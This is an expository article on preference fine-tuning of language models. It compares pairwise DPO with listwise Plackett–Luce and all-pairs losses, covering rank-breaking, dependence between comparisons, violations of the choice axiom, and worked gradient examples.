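# Ranking groups of responses versus comparing pairs in language model fine-tuning: what listwise Bradley–Terry losses add to DPO

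## Preference data, the Bradley–Terry model and Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one response to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with one classification loss. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers have since used DPO or a variant of it to train many well-known open models, including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

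Listwise and groupwise methods extend DPO to three or more responses at once. They are appealing because most preference datasets start out with several responses per prompt, and DPO uses only two. It is less clear whether training on eight ranked responses yields a better model than training on one well-chosen pair from the eight, and the answer depends on details of the loss, the data and the training procedure.

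A language model with adjustable parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers to follow instructions (supervised fine-tuning). A frozen copy of that starting model, π_ref, serves as the reference policy.

### How preference data are made

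Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models, and preference data rely on this. The usual method is to sample several responses to a prompt and have a judge rank or score them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 of them. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of comparisons could have gone the other way with a different labeller. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and treated them as independent examples, the reward model overfitted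 after a single pass, because each response appeared in K−1 separate updates. Putting all comparisons from one prompt into a single batch element prevented the overfitting and took less compute, since the reward model processed each response only once.

AI judges have replaced people in most open preference datasets. The best-known example is UltraFeedback (Cui et al., 2023), which contains both numerical scores and written critiques. Several language models produced four responses per prompt, and GPT-4 scored them on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Most people train on a smaller version. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how this version pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three, picked at random.

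The judgments can also come from a reward model. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) sampled candidate responses from several models, scored them with an off-the-shelf reward model, and put the top eight in a preferred set and the bottom eight in a rejected set. They then discarded the scores, leaving the responses within each set unranked. For mathematics problems, they instead used a rule that checked the final answer and sorted the responses into correct and incorrect.

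Some interfaces also let a labeller mark one response as slightly or much better than another on a five- or eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these answers to a win or loss before training. A win means only that the judge thought the response better than the alternative, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs a model of how they come about. The standard choice dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it, although Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. The Elo ratings of chess players rest on it too. Each response has a hidden score r(x,y), and the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

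P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)].

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x,y₁) gives a shorter form,

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator in the first formula by exp c(x), which cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% probability as scores of 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, however many we collect. Ouyang and colleagues had to set that level themselves by shifting their reward model so that answers written by their labellers had an average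 score of zero.

To fit a reward model, developers maximise the probability of the observed comparisons. This means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l is the loser. The approach assumes that each response has a single score shared by all judges, and that disagreement is noise around it. Real preferences can violate these assumptions, for example when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

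### Reward minus a KL penalty

RLHF and DPO share one objective. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)).

E denotes the average over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was trained on, and that without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

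In RLHF, developers climb towards this objective by reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). But the best possible policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Take one prompt. Writing out the KL term, we want the policy π that maximises the average of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

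log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β.

Now define two quantities:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) sums over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities π_r(y|x) add up to 1. Written in terms of π_r and Z(x), the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_r. The optimal policy π_r is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

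A prompt with only two possible responses shows what β does. Suppose the reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 20% and 80%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the better response to about 40%, and with β = 0.25, to about 93%. The optimal policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, and puts all the probability on the better response as β shrinks towards zero.

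A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), so the formula can't be used in this form.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is optimal for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy is optimal. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

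r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for every response, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores anything that is the same for every response. Substituting this expression for both rewards, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel in the subtraction:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log[π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

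The probability of a human judgement now depends only on two language models, both of which can report the probability of a given response. What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r and fit it to the observed comparisons by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. With the shorthand

s(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l))],

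where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset.

The quantity s(x,y) is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that is more probable than under the reference policy, and negative for one that is less probable. In the toy case with β = 1, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and the optimal policy's implicit rewards are about 0.70 and −0.30. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by log Z(x), about 0.30, so the gap between the two responses is still 1.

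Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this form can express every preference. They group together all reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The functions in a group all predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy, and each group contains a reward of the form s(x,y). However, the equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, and it does not establish whether training on a finite set of pairs keeps the policy near its reference.

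### What the gradient does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters it fastest. For DPO it is

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(s(x,y_l) − s(x,y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

(The appendix of the 2023 paper reverses the two scores inside σ; its main text has the correct order.) A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(s(x,y_l) − s(x,y_w)) scales the gradient and is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight is about 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and about 0.95 when it is 3 lower.

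Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting, and they found that it can make the language model degenerate. Even with the weighting, the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses in a pair, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On a task of writing positive film reviews, it earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In several later comparisons that Lambert reviews, however, reinforcement learning did slightly better than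 DPO. He says DPO remains in use because it is simple and because the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Pairs, lists and groups

Suppose a judge has ranked four responses to a prompt, A above B above C above D. A pairwise loss such as DPO's uses one preferred and one rejected response, say A and D. A listwise loss uses the whole order. A groupwise loss is any loss that couples several responses to a prompt, whether they are ranked or only sorted into good and bad, for example with A and B as good and C and D as bad. Every listwise loss is groupwise, but many groupwise losses use no ranking. A simple example is the all-pairs loss, which averages the DPO loss over every preferred–rejected pair, here A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, and never compares A with B.

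Judges can also give feedback between a single comparison and a full ranking. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) work with two such formats, in which the judge either picks the best response from a set or picks and orders the best k. For the single best, they use the natural extension of Bradley–Terry from two options to many, called a softmax, in which the probability of choosing a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the set.

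The Bradley–Terry model itself covers only two items, so "listwise Bradley–Terry" usually means the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeated softmax choices: the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, it is identical to Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues gave a Plackett–Luce version of DPO in an appendix, and Z(x) cancels there for the same reason as before. *LiPO* (Liu et al., 2024) calls the pairwise loss DPO_BT and the ranking loss DPO_PL. Occasionally, "listwise Bradley–Terry" may instead mean a Bradley–Terry loss summed over all the pairs in a ranking, as in the InstructGPT reward model. With three or more responses, that loss and its gradient differ from those of Plackett–Luce.

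### Offline and online training

Training methods also differ in where the responses come from. In offline training, the dataset is fixed before training starts. DPO was designed for this setting and can learn from responses generated by other models. In online training, the current policy generates new responses during training, and a reward model or a rule scores them. Some methods require online training, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others in its group.

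DPO can run offline, online or anywhere in between. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines a semi-online form in which a separate copy of the model generates the responses and receives the latest parameters only once every *s* training steps. DPO is fully online when *s* = 1.

Rafailov and colleagues' recipe assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy, but most people download a public dataset whose responses came from elsewhere. When the model that generated the responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference policy. Another remedy is to make new pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* sampled two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the current policy and used a small comparison model, PairRM, to choose the winner. It also relabelled the original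 UltraFeedback pairs with PairRM, so that using different judges could not explain a difference in results.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters which models wrote the responses. Datasets from around the time of Tülu 3, in late 2024, included some responses from the model being trained, on the view that a model learns most from comparisons of text it would actually produce. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later took all their preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and all their rejected ones from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. Lambert connects this choice with Delta Learning, the theory that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than which models wrote them.

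In offline training, a group of responses is available only if whoever built the dataset kept them all. In online training, the policy can generate as many responses per prompt as the computing budget allows, but nobody controls how many are good and how many are bad. When Leng and colleagues trained online on mathematics problems, they fixed the size of each group but not the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so a group could contain mostly correct or mostly incorrect answers.

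## What is lost when a ranking is reduced to one pair

Four responses can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If all are equally likely beforehand, a full ranking carries log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Learning only that response A beats response D rules out 12 of the 24 orders, which is one bit. With eight responses there are 40,320 possible orders, so a full ranking carries about 15.3 bits, while a single comparison still carries one.

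"A is the best of four responses and D is the worst" gives much more information than "A beats D". It leaves only two possible orders, because B and C can still swap places, and it carries about 3.6 bits. Anyone who builds a dataset by pairing the best response with the worst has this information about every pair, but the DPO loss doesn't use it. The loss is −log σ(s(x,A) − s(x,D)), the same as if A and D had been drawn at random, and it doesn't include B or C. When all four scores are equal, the loss uses the probability that A beats D, which is 1/2, while the probability that A comes first and D last is 1/12.

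The number of bits in a ranking measures how far it narrows down the possible orders of the responses. It doesn't measure how much the ranking improves a model, because part of any ranking is noise and another part is obvious in advance.

### Random pairs, extreme pairs and all pairs

Statisticians use the term rank-breaking for splitting a ranking into pairwise comparisons. If a judge orders only the top m of K responses, the ranking yields m(2K−m−1)/2 comparisons, according to a formula in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). For example, naming the top two of nine responses in order gives 15 of the 36 possible comparisons.

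Developers rarely keep every comparison. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and train only on the highest and the lowest. The common version of UltraFeedback instead pairs the best response with a random one of the rest. Leng and colleagues use an all-pairs loss that compares each of eight good responses with each of eight bad ones, which covers 64 of the 120 possible pairs. Sorting 16 responses into two equal sets gives 13.7 bits of information, compared with 44.3 bits for ranking them all.

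The choice of pairs also affects whether the scores are correct. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that, if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that A appears anywhere above D in a full ranking is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for A and D alone. Their proof assigns each response a random time, shorter on average for higher scores, and ranks the responses from earliest to latest. This procedure reproduces the Plackett–Luce model, and whether A comes before D depends only on their two times. A pair chosen without looking at the ranking therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model.

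If only the best and worst responses are kept from each ranking, the estimated scores don't converge to the true ones. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes a rule for convergence that Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proved earlier. If the loss compares a position with any lower position, it must compare it with every lower position, at equal weight. Comparing only the best with the worst violates this rule because it skips the positions between them. Using all pairs from a full ranking satisfies it. Comparing the best response with a random other also satisfies it on average, since every lower position is equally likely to be selected.

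Keeping only the top and bottom responses from each ranking can exaggerate the reward gap between them. For example, if exp r is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, A beats C 80% of the time. But among the rankings that have A and C at the two ends, A is on top in 8 out of 9, or 89%. Training on these rankings with a Bradley–Terry loss gives a gap of log 8 ≈ 2.1 between A and C, when the true gap is log 4 ≈ 1.4, and more data will not correct it. In DPO, exaggerated gaps push the policy further from its reference, much as a smaller β would, so a developer who tunes β may compensate for part of the error without noticing.

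All of this assumes that the judge's rankings vary. A reward model that gives the same scores every time always produces the same order, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities are wrong for both random pairs and extreme pairs.

### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

Four responses form six pairs, and choosing the better response in each pair separately can give 64 different sets of answers. Only 24 of these correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle. In a ranking, if A is above B and B is above C, comparing A with C adds no information.

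Comparisons can be dependent even when the result of one does not logically determine the result of another. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of one correct response, A, and two incorrect ones, B and C, all with equal scores. A beats B with probability 1/2 and beats C with probability 1/2. Multiplying these gives 1/4, but the probability that A beats both is 1/3, because A is equally likely to come first, second or third. Given that A has beaten B, its chance of beating C is 2/3.

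The cause is shared noise. In the Plackett–Luce model, as Khetan and Oh describe it, the judge perceives each response's quality with some random error and then sorts the responses by perceived quality. A judge who overrates A will overrate it in every comparison taken from that ranking. If the judge had compared A with B and A with C on separate occasions, the two errors in judging A would have been independent.

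An all-pairs loss sums the logarithms of the pairwise probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities as if the comparisons were independent. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood, as opposed to the joint likelihood of the whole ranking. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) describe splitting a ranking in these terms and call it inherently less efficient because it ignores the structure within the ranking.

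In the example with one correct response, when the scores are equal, the gradient of the joint likelihood pushes A's score up with weight 2/3 and B's and C's down with weight 1/3 each. Summing the two DPO losses gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, as though there were 50% more evidence. Dividing by the number of pairs does not fix this, because it rescales every gradient by the same factor, while the excess depends on the scores. If C is already far behind, B is A's only close competitor and the two gradients are nearly the same.

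Some losses that their developers call listwise rest on the same assumption. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation*, adapt DPO to recommending rarely bought products, where one accepted item stands against K rejected ones. They extend Bradley–Terry to a list by assuming that the pairwise outcomes are mutually independent:

P(y_w beats y₁, …, y_K) = ∏ exp r(y_w) / [exp r(y_w) + exp r(y_ℓ)], multiplied over ℓ = 1, …, K.

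With three rejected items and equal scores, the product is 1/8, whereas the Plackett–Luce probability that the accepted item comes first is 1/4. Li and colleagues then bound their product from above, using the fact that ∏(1 + x_ℓ) exceeds 1 + Σx_ℓ for positive x_ℓ. Applied directly to the product above, with x_ℓ = exp(r(y_ℓ) − r(y_w)), this inequality gives the bound 1/(1 + Σx_ℓ), which is exactly the Plackett–Luce probability that the independence assumption did not produce.

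*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used rankings to collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, and its reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts. At 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, that makes about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, but they come from only 33,000 prompts' rankings. Because comparisons from the same ranking are dependent, the reward model overfitted when they were all shuffled together. Batching by prompt much improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the loss was still a composite likelihood. It divides by K(K−1)/2, the number of comparisons among K responses, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four.

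### How much each cut costs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, examined what InstructGPT loses by splitting rankings into pairs. They compared two ways of estimating a reward from n rankings of K responses. The joint estimator maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of each whole ranking, and the split estimator maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood of all the pairs in each ranking. They assumed that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as when one trains only the last layer of a reward model.

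Both estimators converge to the true reward, with error proportional to 1/√n. With enough data, the joint estimator has the smaller variance. For finite n, Zhu and colleagues' bound is worse for the joint estimator because it grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof. Their simulations are consistent with that explanation. With three random features, rankings of four or nine responses, and up to 500 rankings, the joint estimator had the smaller error as n grew, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four.

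The advantage can be calculated exactly when the K responses to each prompt are nearly equal in quality. The table below covers that case under Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, where H_K is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The last two columns show how many rankings each method needs to estimate the reward as precisely as the joint likelihood does from 100 rankings.

| What the loss uses | Variance per ranking (relative) | Rankings needed, K = 4 | Rankings needed, K = 9 |
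|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking, joint likelihood | (K−1)/(K−H_K) | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs, as if independent | 4(K+1)/(3K) | 106 | 114 |
| Best against worst, gaps rescaled | 2(K−1)/(H_{K−1})² | 114 | 167 |
| One random pair | 2(K−1) | 383 | 1,234 |

Treating the pairs as independent loses little precision. Discarding pairs at random loses a great deal, and pairing the best response with a random other loses just as much. Pairing the best with the worst gives a far more precise estimate than one would expect from a single bit. The loss leaves out B and C, but they were used in choosing the pair, and an extreme pair is more likely to be in the right order than a random one. However, this choice causes the exaggeration described above, by a factor of H_{K−1}, or 1.8 for four responses. These figures change when some responses are much better than others, and they measure only how precisely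 one can estimate a reward, which is only part of what makes a good policy.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. Estimates for rarely seen responses are unreliable, and the policy picks whichever one is overestimated by chance. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly, closes the gap as the number of comparisons grows. The same problem arises with rankings, so a more efficient estimator does not remove it.

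A larger group helps only if the judge ranks the responses in it. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) studies algorithms that choose which k items to show a judge next, again under Plackett–Luce. The minimum number of judgments needed to rank all the items does not depend on k when the judge names only the winner, but learning can be m times as fast when the judge ranks the top m.

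Under Plackett–Luce, then, rankings save data, but enough pairs provide the same information. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that pairwise comparisons are enough to recover every quantity involving three or more options under this model, but not in general. Suppose half of all judges rank A above B above C and the other half rank C above B above A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if all six orders were equally common. The two populations therefore cannot be distinguished from pairwise data, although B is nobody's favourite in the divided population and the favourite of a third of the judges in the other. A Plackett–Luce loss would not capture the difference either, because no set of scores reproduces the divided population.

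### What a ranking itself leaves out

Even a complete and accurate ranking does not show how far apart the responses are in quality. Four responses worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of ten have the same order as four worth 9, 3, 2 and 1. It also does not show whether any of the responses is good.

In principle, the Plackett–Luce model can estimate how much better one response is than another from how often judges reverse their order, because they do so more often when the responses are close in quality. Preference datasets seldom allow this, since most comparisons appear only once. One remedy is to ask judges how much better a response is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that training on these judgments, instead of only on which response is better, produced models with higher ratings and higher scores on preference benchmarks.

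In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength of a preference from signals produced during annotation, such as how long an annotator took to decide. Preference strengths can show how two responses rank even if nobody compared them. For example, if A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is better than C.

Despite its name, ResponseRank does not rank responses to a prompt. It ranks comparisons, from the clearest preference to the faintest, in four steps:

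1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal means the same thing, for example one group per annotator, because some people read faster than others.
2. Order the comparisons in each group by the signal, so that the quickest decision comes first.
3. Score each comparison by the difference between the rewards of its winner and its loser, and add a dummy item with a score of zero at the bottom of the list.
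4. Train the reward model to give this list a high Plackett–Luce probability.

The model learns the direction of each preference from the dummy item, because a comparison can score above zero only if the winner has the higher reward. It learns relative strength from the order among the comparisons. For a group with a single comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so data without any strength signal can be included in the same training run.

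On synthetic data with simulated decision times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. On real text, the results depended on which signal of preference strength was used to order the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged every comparison, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Ordering comparisons by how much the annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Ordering them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Decision times did not help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent filling in ratings and reasons.

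Some of the benefit may come from regularisation, since even a random ordering of the comparisons beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out MultiPref data. On RewardBench 2, however, only informative signals helped. The signal that worked best is expensive to collect because it requires four judgments of every comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies on simulated control tasks, where the gains often fell within the margin of error, but did not use their reward models to train a language model.

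## The Plackett–Luce loss: extending DPO to a full ranking

The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by repeated softmax choices among the responses still left. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the probability of the whole ranking, from the best response y₁ to the worst response y_K:

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K | x) = ∏ exp r(x,y_k) / [exp r(x,y_k) + … + exp r(x,y_K)], where the product runs over k = 1, …, K−1.

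The product has only K−1 factors because one response remains for the last place. If a stands for exp r(x,A), and b, c and d are defined the same way, the order A, B, C, D has probability a/(a+b+c+d) × b/(b+c+d) × c/(c+d).

### From the ranking probability to a loss

As in the derivation of DPO, we next replace each reward r(x,y) with β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Every exponential then contains the factor Z(x)^β, which is the same for all the responses because they answer the same prompt. In each fraction, this factor multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels at every stage, even though the denominators get shorter.

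Putting the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

L_PL = −E[Σ log( exp s(x,y_k) / [exp s(x,y_k) + … + exp s(x,y_K)] )], summed over k = 1, …, K−1,

where s(x,y) is the implicit reward. With K = 2 there is one stage, whose softmax is the Bradley–Terry probability, so the loss becomes −log σ(s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₂)), the DPO loss. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, call the general version PL-DPO. *C2-DPO* (2025) presents it as K−1 classification problems, where the correct class at each stage is the best response still in the list.

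K responses have K! possible orders, but the loss uses only the one given in the dataset. It requires the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy, so the computation grows in proportion to K. Wu and colleagues also note that the loss is convex for a log-linear policy, a simplified model whose scores are linear in its parameters. Gradient descent on such a policy cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

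### What the model assumes about judges

The softmax follows from Luce's choice axiom, an assumption about how people choose that R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959. The axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. If judges pick A twice as often as B when those are the only two responses, they must also pick A twice as often as B from a list of ten.

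If every response has some chance of winning, the axiom allows only one formula. The probability of choosing y from a set is w(y) divided by the sum of the w's in that set, where w(y) is the odds of choosing y over some fixed response, which can be any response. The score of y is log w(y). The Plackett–Luce model extends this from single choices to rankings by also assuming that the judge picks second place as if the winner had never been in the list.

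Khetan and Oh describe a judge who sorts responses by perceived quality. This produces the same probabilities if the noise in the judge's perception is independent across responses and has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The random times in Yamashita and colleagues' proof are another form of this construction, since minus the logarithm of each time equals the response's score plus Gumbel noise.

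The independence assumption is doubtful. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", they split evenly, so the two guesses have equal scores. If "feline" is added with the same score, the softmax predicts that each guess gets a third of the choices. But a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch, so "dog" would keep its half and the other two would get a quarter each. The noise is not independent, because anyone who values "cat" highly also values "feline" highly.

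Near-duplicates can even reverse a preference. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of judges prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and the list contains two near-identical answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. When judges name only the best answer, the 60% split their votes evenly between the two popular answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40%. A softmax fitted to these choices scores the unpopular answer above each popular one by log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. Comparing one answer of each kind correctly puts the popular answer ahead by log(3/2) ≈ 0.41.

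Full rankings do better here than single choices. Suppose the same judges rank all three answers and order the two near-duplicates at random. Maximising the Plackett–Luce likelihood then scores the popular kind higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69. The order is right again, because a judge who puts one popular answer first puts the other second, but the gap is too large.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a real reward model. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who preferred a GPT-4 response to a GPT-3.5 response about 70% of the time. When each training example contained one response from each model, the reward model predicted the annotators' choices on new pairs with about 70% accuracy. When each example contained three GPT-4 responses and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%, although the annotators' preferences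 had not changed. This shows that the failure can happen, but a test on one prompt is little evidence of how often it does. Groups of responses sampled from one policy seem likely to contain near-duplicates, especially when the prompt has a short correct answer.

Using pairs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a method robust if adding a near-copy of an existing response barely changes the learned rewards, and proves that the standard way of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model is not robust. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a weighted version of the loss is robust if similar responses have similar chances of winning.

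Disagreement between judges can also violate the model's assumptions. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, observes that the Plackett–Luce formula has the same form as the likelihood of the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. The next patient to die corresponds to the next response the judge picks. The Cox model requires the ratio between two patients' risks to stay constant over time. For preferences, this implies that the better response has an advantage along the whole rating scale. A response that some people love and others hate has no such advantage over one that everybody finds acceptable, and Nagpal warns that the model will probably misestimate preferences on polarising subjects.

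### A worked example

Suppose a judge ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. Partway through training, their implicit rewards are 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, so the policy ranks B above A, unlike the judge. The exponentials of these rewards are 1.49, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.67.

| Stage | Responses left | Judge's choice | Probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 1.49/5.73 = 0.26 |
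| 2 | B, C, D | B | 2.46/4.24 = 0.58 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 1.11/1.78 = 0.62 |

The product of the three probabilities is 0.094, and the loss is −log 0.094 = 2.36. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, each of the 24 orders has probability 1/24 and the loss is log 24 ≈ 3.18. A probability of 0.094 is not low for these scores, since even the most likely order, B, A, C, D, has a probability of only 0.122.

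The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's score is the sum of the probabilities of choosing that response at each stage where it is still in the list, minus 1 if the judge picks it at one of these stages. For B this gives 0.43 + 0.58 − 1 = +0.01. Training raises a score when its derivative is negative and lowers it when the derivative is positive. The table compares the derivatives with those of two pairwise alternatives.

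| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, full ranking | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.65 |
| DPO on A and D | −0.31 | 0 | 0 | +0.31 |
| DPO summed over all six pairs | −1.36 | +0.10 | +0.36 | +0.90 |

When DPO compares A and D, the derivatives don't depend on B's score. If B's score were 3 instead of 0.9, the policy's error on A and B would be much larger, but the derivatives would still be −0.31 and +0.31.

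The Plackett–Luce derivative for B is close to zero, even though B is in the wrong position, because the two stages nearly cancel. Stage 1 lowers B's score, because B has a 43% chance of taking the place that belongs to A. Stage 2 raises it by almost as much, because B should come next and has only a 58% chance of doing so. The loss therefore corrects the order mainly by raising A's score. Yamashita and colleagues show that, in general, training raises a response's score exactly when its choice probabilities, summed up to and including the stage where the judge picks it, total less than 1. For B the total is 1.01. If B's score were 3, the total would be 1.78 and the derivative +0.78, so training would lower the score strongly. Training always raises the score of the judge's top response and lowers that of the bottom one.

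Summing DPO over all six pairs also takes B into account, but it gives larger derivatives because it counts the dependent comparisons as separate evidence. The upward push on A is 1.36, and the ratio of the downward push on D to the push on A is about two thirds. Under Plackett–Luce, that ratio is almost nine tenths.

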